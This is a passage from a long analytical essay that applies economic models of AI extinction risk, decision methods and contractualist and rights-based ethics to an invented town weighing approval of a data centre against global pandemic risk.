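In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everybody. Jones says the risk figures are "completely made up" and uses them to show how the answer depends on the assumptions.

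A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or about six times average consumption. A 1% chance of losing it is therefore an expected loss of about 6% of consumption, while AI adds 10%, so using AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. Using AI stops being worthwhile when a year of life is worth ten times consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss starts at 12%, so using AI is never worthwhile.

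How soon society should stop using AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Jones calls this γ (gamma), and it is the same quantity as η in the distributional weights. With γ = 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. Society should then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, so people who are already comfortable would risk almost everything for a small gain. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

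A second model has a one-off risk of extinction. AI permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, or makes income infinite at once, and it may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk that society should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
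|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite income justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a large one because extra years do not lose their value in the way extra income does. Putting more weight on the future widens this gap. In one of Jones's cases with infinite income and γ = 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% without longer lives and raises it from 30% to 91% with them. The rise to 91% comes partly from assuming that lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

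Figures this high are a reason to doubt the model rather than to worry less about extinction. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. He also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. A society that could have the same cures 20 years later at a tenth of the risk would usually do better to wait, though some people alive today would die before the cures arrived.

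Houlden's extension of the model, *'The AI Dilemma'*, finds that the case for accepting a high risk is weaker if the economy can grow without advanced AI. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in its code and showed that a pause is sometimes the best choice. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner consider a risk that mounts as the economy grows. Extinction is then certain eventually, and growing four times as fast halves humanity's expected survival time. They too find that very little risk is acceptable when the equivalent of γ is above 1, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

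The choice of γ also links the global question to the local one. Anyone who sets η at 2 to protect the town's poorer neighbours should, to be consistent, accept very little extinction risk in exchange for higher incomes. But the model is about whether a whole society should use AI, with everyone sharing in the growth, so it can't show whether one data centre is worth building. If the growth never reaches the shopkeeper in Lagos, she could fairly object to a risk that Jones's average person would accept.

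Two later papers strengthen the case for caution. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. In his main case, the risk is 1% over a decade. Unlimited spending could halve it, and spending a year's output would achieve half of that reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income each year on reducing the risk, even ignoring the benefits to future generations.

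Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The result depends heavily on how well the spending works, which he had to assume. The town has the same difficulty with its checks on customers, which are well worth $5 million if they halve the risk but not if dangerous users can easily get round them.

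Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the benefits may also come later than the risks. Growth depends on automating nearly every task, since the tasks that still need people hold back the rest, but someone who uses AI to break into a virology laboratory or the financial system needs to find only one weak point. In the 2023 model, the growth and the danger arrive together, so if the 2026 paper is right about the timing, the model's acceptable risks are too high.

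### Scoring options on separate criteria

Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions with great uncertainty, because it does not deal well with shared benefits or with harms that nobody can quantify. They describe other risk management methods, but find that the suitability of all of them for the most advanced AI "remains largely untested". There is therefore no track record showing that either of the two alternatives below would lead to better decisions about AI.

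In multi-criteria analysis, decision-makers score each option on several criteria, weight each criterion and add up the weighted scores. They don't need to convert everything into money. Suppose the town scores three options from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), assuming the project would not move elsewhere. The council gives half the weight to the town's finances, while the nearest residents give half to life near the site.

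| Criterion | Council's weight | Neighbours' weight | Refuse | Approve as planned | Approve with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town finances | 50% | 20% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Life near the site | 20% | 50% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Global safety | 30% | 30% | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| **Total with council's weights** | | | 50 | 50 | **65** |
| **Total with neighbours' weights** | | | **80** | 20 | 35 |

The table shows where the two groups disagree. They accept the same scores and give global safety the same weight, so they can stop arguing about the facts and discuss how much the neighbours' peace and quiet should count against the town's income. A cost-benefit total would have hidden that choice in the $12 million figure.

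The scores can also hide how much the options differ. If the choice is only between refusing and approving as planned, refusal gets 100 for global safety and approval gets 0, whatever the displacement rate d. But refusal prevents ten times as many deaths if d is 0 as it does if d is 0.9, so a council that keeps the weight at 30% in both cases is valuing each death ten times as highly in the second. The weight should depend on how much the best and worst options differ in global safety, and people who set it by simply saying how important safety is to them will usually get it wrong.

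Adding criteria can also change the result without adding any facts. A developer that persuades the council to score tax revenue, public services and local investment separately may get credit for the same money three times. A good score on one criterion can also make up for a terrible score on another. Ziosi and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make an AI system unacceptable overall. If it should, the council needs to set a limit on each such risk as well as give it a weight.

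### Testing options across many futures

Cost-benefit analysis needs a probability for each outcome, or at least an average. Robust decision making is designed for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. Analysts test each option in many plausible futures, find the ones where it does badly, and change the option to do better in them. Planners already use the method for climate and disaster risks, where they may have to choose a reservoir's size without knowing how much rain will fall.

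For the town, the two biggest unknowns are the displacement rate and the added risk. The table uses a low added risk of 0.15 in a million and a high one of 15 in a million.

| Total compared with refusal, $m a year | Approve as planned | Approve with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, d = 0.5 | +32 | +33 |
| Low risk, d = 0.9 | +21 | +22 |
| High risk, d = 0.5 | −562 | +33 |
| High risk, d = 0.9 | −98 | +497 |

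Approval as planned does well if the risk is low and terribly if it is high. Approval with checks beats refusal in all four futures, so the council can choose it without agreeing on the risk. At d = 0.5, the total is the same whether the risk is high or low, because refusal and the checks would each prevent half the expected deaths.

The result depends heavily on which futures the analysts include. If the risk is high, approval with checks is worse than refusal whenever d is below about 0.47, and $547 million a year worse when d is 0. Leaving out such cases amounts to treating them as too unlikely to matter, so choosing which futures to include still involves a judgement about probability. Including every conceivable future doesn't solve this, because almost any option fails in at least one of them.

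The table also assumes that the checks work. If they don't reduce the risk at all, approving with them loses $567 million a year when the risk is high and d is 0.5. An analyst would add that future and look for a way to limit the damage, for example by letting the town approve one building first and the rest only after outside auditors have tried to rent computers under false names. The method is most useful here, because it can improve a proposal even when people can't agree on its chances of success. It helps less once the options are fixed and each is disastrous in some future, because the council then has to decide which of those futures to take seriously.

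## Testing the result against each person's objection

Cost-benefit analysis lets small gains to enough people outweigh a large loss to one person. T. M. Scanlon rejected this reasoning in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the main statement of a theory called contractualism. On his view, an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one somebody could reasonably reject. People may object only because of how a principle affects them personally, and nobody may combine their objections. We compare objections individually and choose the option whose strongest objection is weakest.

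In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician called Jones is getting painful electric shocks from television equipment during the World Cup final. Rescuing him would interrupt the match for millions of viewers. With enough viewers, their annoyance might add up to more than his pain, but Scanlon thinks we should still rescue him because no single viewer would suffer nearly as much as he would.

Suppose the invented town approves its data centre and pays the nearest residents nothing. Each of them loses $2,500 a year, while refusal would cost each of the other residents $1,500. The nearest residents have the stronger objection, so approval is wrong by this test, even though the town as a whole would gain $18 million. Approval would still be wrong if only one person lived nearby.

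Compensating the nearest residents for their loss would cost each of the others about $441, a much weaker objection than a $2,500 loss. The strongest local objection would then be to refusal, because each of the others would give up the remaining $1,059.

However, money does not resolve every objection. Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) imagines a rule that lets people fire a mostly loaded revolver at a stranger's legs if they fully compensate anyone they hit. Victims could reject this rule because of how it treats them, no matter how much they were paid. Richard Hilton may have had a similar objection in Hermantown. People in Boxtown could also object to xAI running turbines nearby without an air permit, regardless of the effect on their health.

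### Before or after the outcome is known

Contractualists disagree about how to measure a person's objection to a risk. Some measure it ex ante, by the prospects the person faces before anyone knows the outcome. Others measure it ex post, by what happens to whoever suffers the harm, discounted by how likely that outcome is.

Ex ante, the shopkeeper in Lagos faces an added 1.5-in-a-billion chance of death each year. At $10 million a life, that risk costs her 1.5 cents, and she gets about half a cent in services, so her objection is worth about one cent. The same is true for everyone else outside the town. (Contractualists need not measure objections in money, but doing so makes them easier to compare.) Since contractualists may not add these objections together, the 12 expected deaths count for almost nothing in the decision. A single outsider's objection would match the $1,059 only if the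 project caused about 850,000 expected deaths a year.

Ex post, each of the 8 million people who die in the bad outcome has an objection to being killed. Approval adds only a 1.5-in-a-million chance of that outcome, so each objection is worth $15. This is a thousand times the value of the same risk ex ante, but still far below $1,059.

The result would be very different if the project caused 12 separate deaths a year at random around the world. Somebody would almost certainly die, and that person's objection would count nearly in full.

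| Invented town, d = 0 | Strongest objection to approval | Strongest objection to refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, ex ante | $2,500, from a nearest resident | $1,500 | Refuse |
| Nearest residents paid $2,500, ex ante | 1 cent, from anyone elsewhere | $1,059 | Approve |
| Nearest residents paid $2,500, ex post, one possible catastrophe | $15, from each of 8 million victims | $1,059 | Approve |
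| Nearest residents paid $2,500, ex post, 12 separate deaths | About $10m, from whoever dies | $1,059 | Refuse |

So an ex post contractualist would forbid a project that reliably kills 12 people a year, yet allow one with a small chance of killing 8 million, even though both have the same expected number of deaths. This conclusion is hard to accept, especially if a huge catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

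### The case for each version

Johann Frick defended the ex ante version in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Ex post, a child who dies has the strongest objection, so every child should get the vaccine that paralyses.

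Frick thinks this is a mistake. If there were only one child, Ann, and life with a paralysed leg were four-fifths as good as life in full health, anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the riskier vaccine. It would give her 99.9% of the value of full health on average, instead of 80%. The same reasoning applies to every other child, so it seems strange to give them all a vaccine that is worse for each of them.

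This argument is strong when everyone takes a risk for their own benefit. But the shopkeeper's prospects get worse so that residents of a distant town can have lower taxes or better services, and nobody looking after her interests would choose that for her.

Frick also considers a case where people's prospects conflict. A miner called Jones will die unless we pay for an expensive rescue. Spending the same money on safety could reduce the chance of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, which would save two lives on average. Frick favours rescuing Jones, since no other miner has nearly as much at stake. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick accepts that at some number it would be wrong to rescue Jones. He thinks that other moral considerations, such as the total loss of life, must then override contractualism. Rüger replies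 that supporters of the ex post version could defend their theory in the same way. Frick's concession matters for AI because billions of people are at risk.

Rüger also argues that the ex ante version gives too much weight to our ignorance. In the example, a villain holds 26 people in separate boxes, 25 strong and one weak. We must let him either kill the person in the weak box or slightly but permanently disfigure the other 25. If the boxes are transparent and we can see that Zeta is in the weak one, contractualists would protect her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. On a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health, with disfigurement at 9.5, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain kills the person in the weak box and 9.52 if he disfigures the others. The ex ante version therefore favours letting Zeta die, just because we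 don't know that she is the one in the weak box.

The result also depends on how many people are in the strong boxes, even though the number doesn't change what each of them would suffer. Rüger thinks this brings back the adding-up that contractualists wanted to avoid. His objection applies to the data centre too, since the deaths in a man-made pandemic would be just as real even though nobody could have named the victims in advance.

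But the ex post version can forbid far too much. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the dilemma. If people can object ex post, the risks that most public policies create are hard to justify. If they can object only ex ante, it is unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis. The two do differ in the invented town, because the people who gain are not the people who bear the risk. With d at 0, the project fails cost-benefit analysis by $62 million a year, but the ex ante version allows it once the nearest residents receive their payment.

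Scanlon first took the ex post view but, as Rüger notes, later changed his mind and credited Frick's work. Neither the ex post nor the ex ante view seems enough to settle a decision about global risk by itself.

### Compensation for risk or for harm

The two versions also differ on compensation. In Endörfer's main example, ten million people live under flight paths but never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being badly injured by debris from a plane. One of them, an Amish farmer called Jeb, loses an arm. Airlines could pay each injured person $500,000, enough to make up for the harm, or pay everyone at risk 50 cents.

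The two payments have the same expected value, so someone who cares only about expected value has no reason ex ante to prefer the $500,000. If the airlines offered everyone a dollar instead, the dollar would be the better deal by that measure, but Jeb would get one dollar for losing his arm. Endörfer calls this result callous and thinks it counts heavily against the ex ante version.

One could reply that most people would prefer insurance to a dollar, but Endörfer answers that they would still give up the insurance for a large enough payment, such as $10,000. Paying ten million people that much would cost $100 billion, which is absurd when compensating the ten or so who are injured would cost about $5 million. But a contractualist can't object to the total if each contributor pays only a small share, so Endörfer's criticism still applies.

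In the invented town, the ex ante version supports a yearly payment based on what each household can expect to lose. The ex post version also supports a fund for people who are harmed much more than expected, such as someone whose asthma gets worse because of the generators. The town should probably have both, though it may be hard to prove that the generators caused the harm.

Neither kind of compensation works for the global risk. Sending 1.5 cents a year to everyone on Earth would cost more than the payments are worth. Compensating for 8 million deaths after a catastrophe would take $80 trillion, more than half of the world's yearly output, and the people who died could not receive it.

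Endörfer accepts that nothing can compensate a person for death. He would generally forbid an activity if it is nearly certain to kill someone and the alternative would not cause a comparable harm. If fewer people would die with the activity than without it, he would allow it, as with ambulances that break speed limits. He leaves open how far to discount an objection when death is less than nearly certain. A yearly chance of 1.5 in a million is far from nearly certain, so his main rule does not protect the shopkeeper.

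### Far-future risks and malaria nets

Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism gives little support to most efforts to protect people in the far future. She imagines that Arthur will die without an expensive treatment. The same money could buy a pill for 100 million people, each with a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease. The pill would save 5,000 lives on average, but Arthur has by far the strongest claim ex ante.

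Ex post, the answer depends on whether the risks are linked. If they are independent, roughly 5,000 people will die without the pill. Some of their claims are as strong as Arthur's, and many contractualists think that numbers can break a tie, so they would choose the pill. But if a single event will kill either all 100 million people or none, each person's claim is only 0.005% as strong as Arthur's, and his claim is again the strongest. Curran points out that asteroids, supervolcanoes and rogue AI create linked risks.

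People in the far future have even weaker claims because nobody can reliably do much to improve their prospects. There may be vast numbers of them, but contractualists cannot add their claims together. Curran reaches this conclusion even though she grants that future people can object in the same way as people alive today and sets aside the problem that our choices affect who will be born.

Many readers will see this as a reason to reject contractualism. Curran considers a city of ten million people below a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of killing them all. The government can either remove the danger or save one patient, Donald. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives on average, but Donald has the strongest individual claim. Curran agrees that a theory requiring governments to save Donald would be very hard to accept.

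Her first reply is to judge a whole programme of disaster prevention instead of each project, since a large programme will almost certainly save somebody. This does not help much if the programme has only a 70% chance of saving anyone, and it also justifies useless projects if they belong to a good programme. Her second reply is that we know how to protect people from many natural disasters. Earthquake-resistant buildings save lives whenever an earthquake comes, so the chance that they will help someone grows over time. She thinks efforts to prevent far-future catastrophes lack this advantage, because we can't be confident that they work.

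The danger from AI falls between these cases. It threatens people alive today, so the argument for reducing it does not depend on controlling the far future, but there is little evidence about which safeguards work. Disease monitoring is easier to defend than most safeguards because it would also help in a natural pandemic.

Judging a whole programme instead of one town's vote makes a large difference to the invented example. Scanlon's test is about general principles, so it makes sense to consider a rule for all AI computing as well. The total risk was a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 8 million people, which makes each victim's ex post objection worth $10,000. Suppose that checks on who rents the computers would halve this risk everywhere. If their cost were proportional to computing everywhere, they would cost about $1.7 billion a year, or $1.70 for each of a billion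 users. The strongest objection to the checks is then worth $1.70, while each victim's objection to going without them is worth $5,000. Even ex ante, the checks are worth $5 a year to each person on Earth. Both the ex post and ex ante versions of the test therefore support the rule, although they allow a single town to approve a data centre without checks.

This does not contradict Curran, because the people competing with the victims risk only a little money, whereas Arthur stands to lose his life. Even an objection worth $10,000 would be far too weak to outweigh his.

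Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* uses the ex ante version to argue for giving to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes mosquito nets, ahead of most work to prevent human extinction. A net lowers one child's risk of death by much more than a typical donation to prevent extinction lowers any one person's risk. The post assumes that work to prevent extinction might lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. A commenter suggests that a net might lower a child's risk of death by 0.3 percentage points, which is 30 times as much.

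Rethink Priorities concedes that work on AI risk would be the better choice if extinction were likely enough in the near future and the work could reduce the risk enough. It doubts that most people believe this. On the figures above, the work would have to cut the risk by more than 0.3 percentage points to be the better choice, which would be a huge effect for one donor but perhaps not for a government.

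Readers also pointed out that the argument may not support nets either. Suppose saving Mary from a rare disease costs $1 billion, or about $3 from each American, which is roughly the price of a net. Mary will certainly die without help, while each child who might receive a net has only a small chance of dying, so the ex ante version favours Mary, even though the nets would save a very large number of children. Bob Fischer, who wrote the post with an anonymous collaborator, replied that this is a serious problem but not a decisive one, because he uses contractualism as one theory among several and looks for actions that many of them support. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument for nets much weaker than the post's title suggests.

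### Adding up only the serious claims

Partial aggregation is a compromise between adding up every claim and adding up none. Alex Voorhoeve, in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), proposed adding up weaker claims only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest competing claim. For example, saving many people from paralysis could outweigh saving one person from death, but preventing headaches could not, however many people it spared.

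To apply this to the invented town, we have to decide whether to discount the claims for probability before or after comparing them. If we discount first, each victim of the catastrophe has a claim worth $15. That is about a seventieth of the $1,059 at stake for a resident, so it is probably too small to count, and the town may approve the project.

If we compare the harms first, death is far more serious than losing $1,059 a year, so we would ignore the residents' money, add up only the deaths, and conclude that the town must refuse. But this approach would also forbid delivering ice cream by lorry, because lorries will eventually kill somebody and no one's enjoyment of ice cream is comparable to a death.

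The line between serious and trivial claims is also hard to draw. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post points out that an ice cream might be worth one second of life. It then seems arbitrary to say that the ice cream stops counting when one more second is at stake, but repeating this step would eventually let ice creams count against whole lives. Voorhoeve's proposal needs a cutoff, and people will disagree about where to put it.

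Curran, in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that if aggregation is limited, the claims in favour of preventing far-future catastrophes are very weak. The case for protecting people from AI today is stronger, at least when we judge AI computing as a whole. Each victim's claim is then worth $10,000, which is clearly large enough to count against $1,059 even after discounting. Partial aggregation therefore gives a national regulator a stronger reason to restrict AI computing than it gives one town to refuse a data centre.

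### A right not to be put at risk

Some philosophers start from rights instead of comparing objections. If the shopkeeper has a right not to be put at risk, a town can't override it just because a resident has more to gain.

Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed such a right in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) and was doubtful about it. Almost everything we do puts others at some risk. Lighting a gas stove, for example, slightly raises the neighbours' chance of dying in an explosion, so an absolute right against every risk would forbid it.

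*Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (David McCarthy, 1997) defends a right against risk. Endörfer notes that McCarthy is one of several philosophers who have suggested that compensation can make it permissible to impose a risk. If the data centre had to compensate everyone for their added risk, it would owe 8 billion people 1.5 cents each a year, or $120 million in total. That is more than twice the $58 million that the town and the users of its services gain, so the project could not afford to go ahead unless it became much safer. Outsiders do better under this rule than under either version of contractualism, but only if somebody collects the money and spends it for their benefit.

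Another approach is to ask everyone affected for consent. Doctors can usually do this because a treatment mainly affects the patient. A data centre affects everyone, so this rule would give each of 8 billion people a veto. It would also stop roads, power stations and most new technology. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that anything less than a right to opt out should not count as informed consent.

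Hansson offered a different standard in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Drivers, for example, put one another at risk, but nearly everyone benefits from road transport. People who never drive can still benefit from ambulances and deliveries, but they would have a good objection if a road brought them only danger and fumes.

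AI deployment does not yet meet this standard for everyone. In the invented example, the shopkeeper bears 1.5 cents of risk for half a cent of services. She has no say in the safety rules and no comparable power to put the townspeople at risk for her own benefit. A defender of the project could reply that Hansson's test applies to the whole system and that AI may bring her better medicine or a higher income. Those benefits could eventually make the exchange fair, but the promise of them does not show that the system works to her advantage now.

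Comparing AI to driving has a further problem. Small risks on the road are spread over many journeys, so most people receive the benefits for years. An AI catastrophe could kill 8 million people before they had received much benefit. To meet Hansson's standard, developers and governments would have to reduce that risk and give outsiders a real share of the benefits and some influence over the rules.

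Giving a hospital or water utility access to Mythos comes closer, because the outsiders who bear the risk of a leak may also use software that the institution helps repair. The exchange is fairer if institutions from poorer countries can join too.

Häggström notes that even his reckless taxi driver asks the passengers first, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the people his company's models might endanger. Häggström argues for collective democratic consent rather than a veto for each person. That consent would come through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, which he did not see happening when he wrote in August 2025.

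The American votes on data centres in November 2026 did not meet his standard either, because they were mostly about land use. An election that did meet it could give only Americans' collective consent. Other governments would have to agree on behalf of their own citizens, and it is unclear who could consent for people whose government does not hold free elections.

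## Deciding how far officials may favour their own community

The invented town's residents elect their mayor and pay her salary, while the shopkeeper in Lagos cannot hold her accountable. With a displacement rate of 0.5, the data centre brings the town $18 million a year and costs the rest of the world $40 million. The mayor would approve it if she counted only residents, but refuse it if she counted everyone equally. Most people expect a mayor to do something in between. They would think it odd if she spent the road budget on potholes in another country, and much worse if she piped the town's sewage into a neighbour's reservoir.

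### Impartiality and special obligations

Peter Singer gave the best-known argument for impartiality in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He argued that anyone who walks past a drowning child ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. He saw no reason why it should matter whether the child is ten yards away or in another country, as long as help would work equally well. William Godwin had gone further in 1793. He thought that if a fire trapped your mother and a great public benefactor, and you could save only one, you should save the benefactor. Goodin observes in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) that few people have accepted this conclusion as calmly as Godwin did.

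An impartial view can still allow a good deal of favouritism. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The special obligations objection*, explore how far utilitarianism can accommodate it. The mayor knows which of the town's roads flood, and nobody else has the job of finding out, so the world probably does better if mayors look after their own towns. But on this view her favouritism is justified only as a means to good results for everyone, so it isn't justified when it makes things worse overall, as it would here with d at 0.5.

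Other philosophers think that relationships matter in themselves. They can give rise to special obligations, which are duties we owe to particular people beyond what we owe to everyone. Scheffler (1995), in *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, discusses special obligations that come from belonging to a family, a community or a nation. People usually think they should sacrifice more to help a brother than a stranger, and that they may sometimes have to help the brother first even if the stranger's need is more urgent. David Miller defends national membership as a source of such obligations in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, a reply to his critic Nils Holtug. He thinks that people who dismiss nationality as morally arbitrary are assuming what they need to prove. However, Miller also believes that everyone must respect foreigners' basic human rights, and his argument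 is about nations, so it may not apply to towns.

Scheffler describes two objections to these obligations. The first is that nobody should acquire extra duties merely by finding themselves in a group. This has little force against a mayor, who stood for election and promised to serve the town. The second is that the obligations are unfair to outsiders. Suppose A and B form a group that benefits them both, and C is left out. If A and B must now put each other first, C misses the benefits of membership and also gets lower priority in their decisions. This is especially hard to justify if C was already poorer. A mayor's promise to her town has the same defect, because it partly disadvantages the shopkeeper, who never agreed to it.

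### People with nobody to protect them

Goodin thinks special obligations are mostly a way of dividing up general ones. If hundreds of bathers swim out to save a drowning man, they will get in one another's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard to carry out the duty they all share. In the same way, each patient in a hospital is assigned to a doctor, and each person in the world is assigned to a state.

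This works only if everyone has a protector. If a clerical error leaves a patient off every doctor's list, all the doctors become responsible for that patient. Similarly, Goodin thinks that if someone's state cannot or will not protect them, all states together become responsible for them. Until one state takes on that responsibility, no state should press its own citizens' claims strongly at that person's expense.

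The shopkeeper has a government, but Nigeria cannot inspect a data centre in another country or decide who rents its computers. For this risk, she is close to being the patient on nobody's list. Goodin was writing about states, but his argument extends naturally to towns. He compares states with lawyers, who may fight single-mindedly for their clients only if everyone has a lawyer. If a national regulator or a treaty limited the risk from AI computing, the mayor could bargain for her town as hard as she liked, but without such a limit she also has to give some thought to people outside it.

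Goodin's theory is less helpful on how much thought a mayor should give the shopkeeper. Under the theory, everyone shares responsibility for protecting him, but it isn't assigned to any particular mayor. A mayor could correctly reply that her national government is much better placed to protect him, but he remains unprotected if the government also leaves the job to someone else.

### Harming outsiders and failing to help them

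The most useful distinction here is between harming people and not helping them. *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties* (Daskal, 2013) describes a ranking that the philosopher Thomas Pogge draws from common-sense morality. The duty not to harm comes first, followed by duties to help, which run from "next of kin" down to "unrelated foreigners". Favouring your own people therefore belongs mainly in decisions about whom to help. Pogge compares someone who saves $80 by not sponsoring a child in Mali, who then dies, with someone who kills such a child for $80. The second person acts much worse, although the gain and the loss are the same.

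International law makes a similar distinction, and sometimes protects foreigners better than citizens. Goodin notes that a government may let a factory's fumes harm its own people, or dam a river to the disadvantage of those downstream, but may not do either to people across the border. American law at the time capped nuclear operators' liability at $560 million, but the cap would not have limited what Canadians were due if a partial meltdown at the Fermi reactor near Detroit had polluted Canada.

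One explanation is that a country is a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits, so it should not impose those burdens on non-members. Goodin rejects this because such a club would also have no reason to look after people too disabled to contribute. His own theory supports the same rule because it gives each state the job of protecting its citizens from injuries that others inflict.

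The law gives less protection against a small risk than against fumes. In the Trail Smelter case, over a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged farms in Washington State, the tribunal ruled in 1941 that the harm had to be serious and the evidence clear and convincing. Nobody could meet that standard for an added risk of 1.5 in a million. But a mayor who believes the estimate still has a reason to act on it, even if the risk can't be proved in court.

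Some people would allow more favouritism towards one's own than the law does. Scheffler mentions the view that someone may harm a stranger to get a badly needed benefit for their own child, and calls it more controversial than the other forms of priority. This view would hardly help the town's case, because an average gain of $900 a year per resident is unlikely to count as badly needed.

The political philosopher Joshua Cohen thinks Pogge's distinction matters much less than Pogge supposes. Cohen considers it a "theological distraction" to ask whether rich people caused severe suffering that they could end at little cost. He may be right, but his argument strengthens outsiders' claims to be helped without weakening their claims not to be harmed.

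Officials also face limits on how far they may favour their own community when handing out benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when a technology is the only way to secure a human right, such as a medicine in an epidemic, the need can override the owner's right to keep it. They don't think most uses of AI have reached that point. A hospital board with access to Mythos may therefore repair its own systems before helping another hospital. But the board must not accept the model if it cannot keep the model secure, because a leak would endanger other hospitals' patients.

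### Which side an added risk falls on

The data centre's global risk counts as a harm rather than a failure to help, since approval exposes the shopkeeper to a danger she would not otherwise face. A defender could object that the town itself kills nobody, because the pandemic in the example needs a criminal to start it and a company to rent out the computers. Enabling a harm does seem less serious than doing it. But a landlord who lets a warehouse to a careless chemical dealer could not tell the people poisoned that he had merely failed to help them, and it would be no excuse that they lived abroad.

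This means that the mayor should give an outsider's added risk of death the same weight as a resident's. It does not forbid approval, because people impose small risks on one another all the time.

Displacement complicates this because, if d were 1, the shopkeeper would be no worse off than if the town had refused, so on the usual understanding of harm the town would not have harmed her. Pogge distrusts tests that measure harm against what came before or what would have happened otherwise. Segregation laws harmed Black Americans, for example, even though life under them was far better than under slavery. He asks instead whether an institution foreseeably leaves people's human rights unmet when a feasible alternative would not. An AI industry that does not check its customers might fail this test if checks are as cheap and effective as they are in the invented example.

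Daskal thinks Pogge's concept of harm is too broad. Taking part in an institution that kills people is comparable to killing, but taking part in one that fails to rescue them is comparable only to failing to rescue. On this account, an industry that makes a pandemic more likely does harm, while one that neglects malaria fails to help.

So displacement reduces the harm but doesn't turn it into a withheld benefit. With d at 0.9, approval still adds 1.2 expected deaths a year. Pogge also thinks people who take part in a harmful system can meet their duty by compensating its victims or working to reform it. If refusing would achieve almost nothing, the mayor could therefore approve the project with whatever checks she can get, then lobby for a national rule.

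### How much partiality approval needs

Suppose the mayor ignores these distinctions and applies one discount to everything outside the town, including deaths. The table shows how little an outsider's dollar must count, compared with a resident's, for approval to pass. The weighted column counts the poorer residents' costs double, which cuts the town's gain to $6 million.

| Displacement rate (d) | World's net loss per year | Outsider's dollar must count for less than: unweighted | Outsider's dollar must count for less than: weighted |
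|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80m | 23 cents | 8 cents |
| 0.5 | $40m | 45 cents | 15 cents |
| 0.9 | $8m | no discount needed | 75 cents |

The mayor would be treating one resident's life as worth more than two outsiders' lives at 45 cents, and nearly seven at 15 cents. Using the weighted figures would also be awkward, since a council that counts its poorer residents' losses double because they have less money would have to discount the losses of the shopkeeper, who probably has less still.

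A mayor who respects the distinction between harming and helping would discount only the services that outsiders receive, which makes approval harder to justify. At a displacement rate d of 0.5, the project gives outsiders $20 million in services and causes expected deaths valued at $60 million. If she ignores the services entirely, she is weighing an $18 million gain against a $60 million loss, and the displacement rate at which approval breaks even rises from 0.775 to 0.85. Partiality helps the case for this data centre only if she discounts outsiders' deaths, and that is the hardest kind of partiality to defend.

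Governments have still steeply discounted harm to foreigners. In 2017 the first Trump administration stopped counting climate damage outside the United States when it judged regulations, even though Americans were helping to cause that damage. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that the official estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide had fallen from about $50 to $7.

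### Elected officials

David Willis and Jeff McNeely, the North Carolina representatives who argued against local pauses on data centres, wrote that "we don't want the jobs and tax revenue going to Virginia or Georgia", according to Carolina Journal. This is a respectable reason to favour their own state. Georgia has no right to those jobs, and North Carolina does not harm Georgians by winning them. A mayor can likewise compete for the $30 million in tax revenue.

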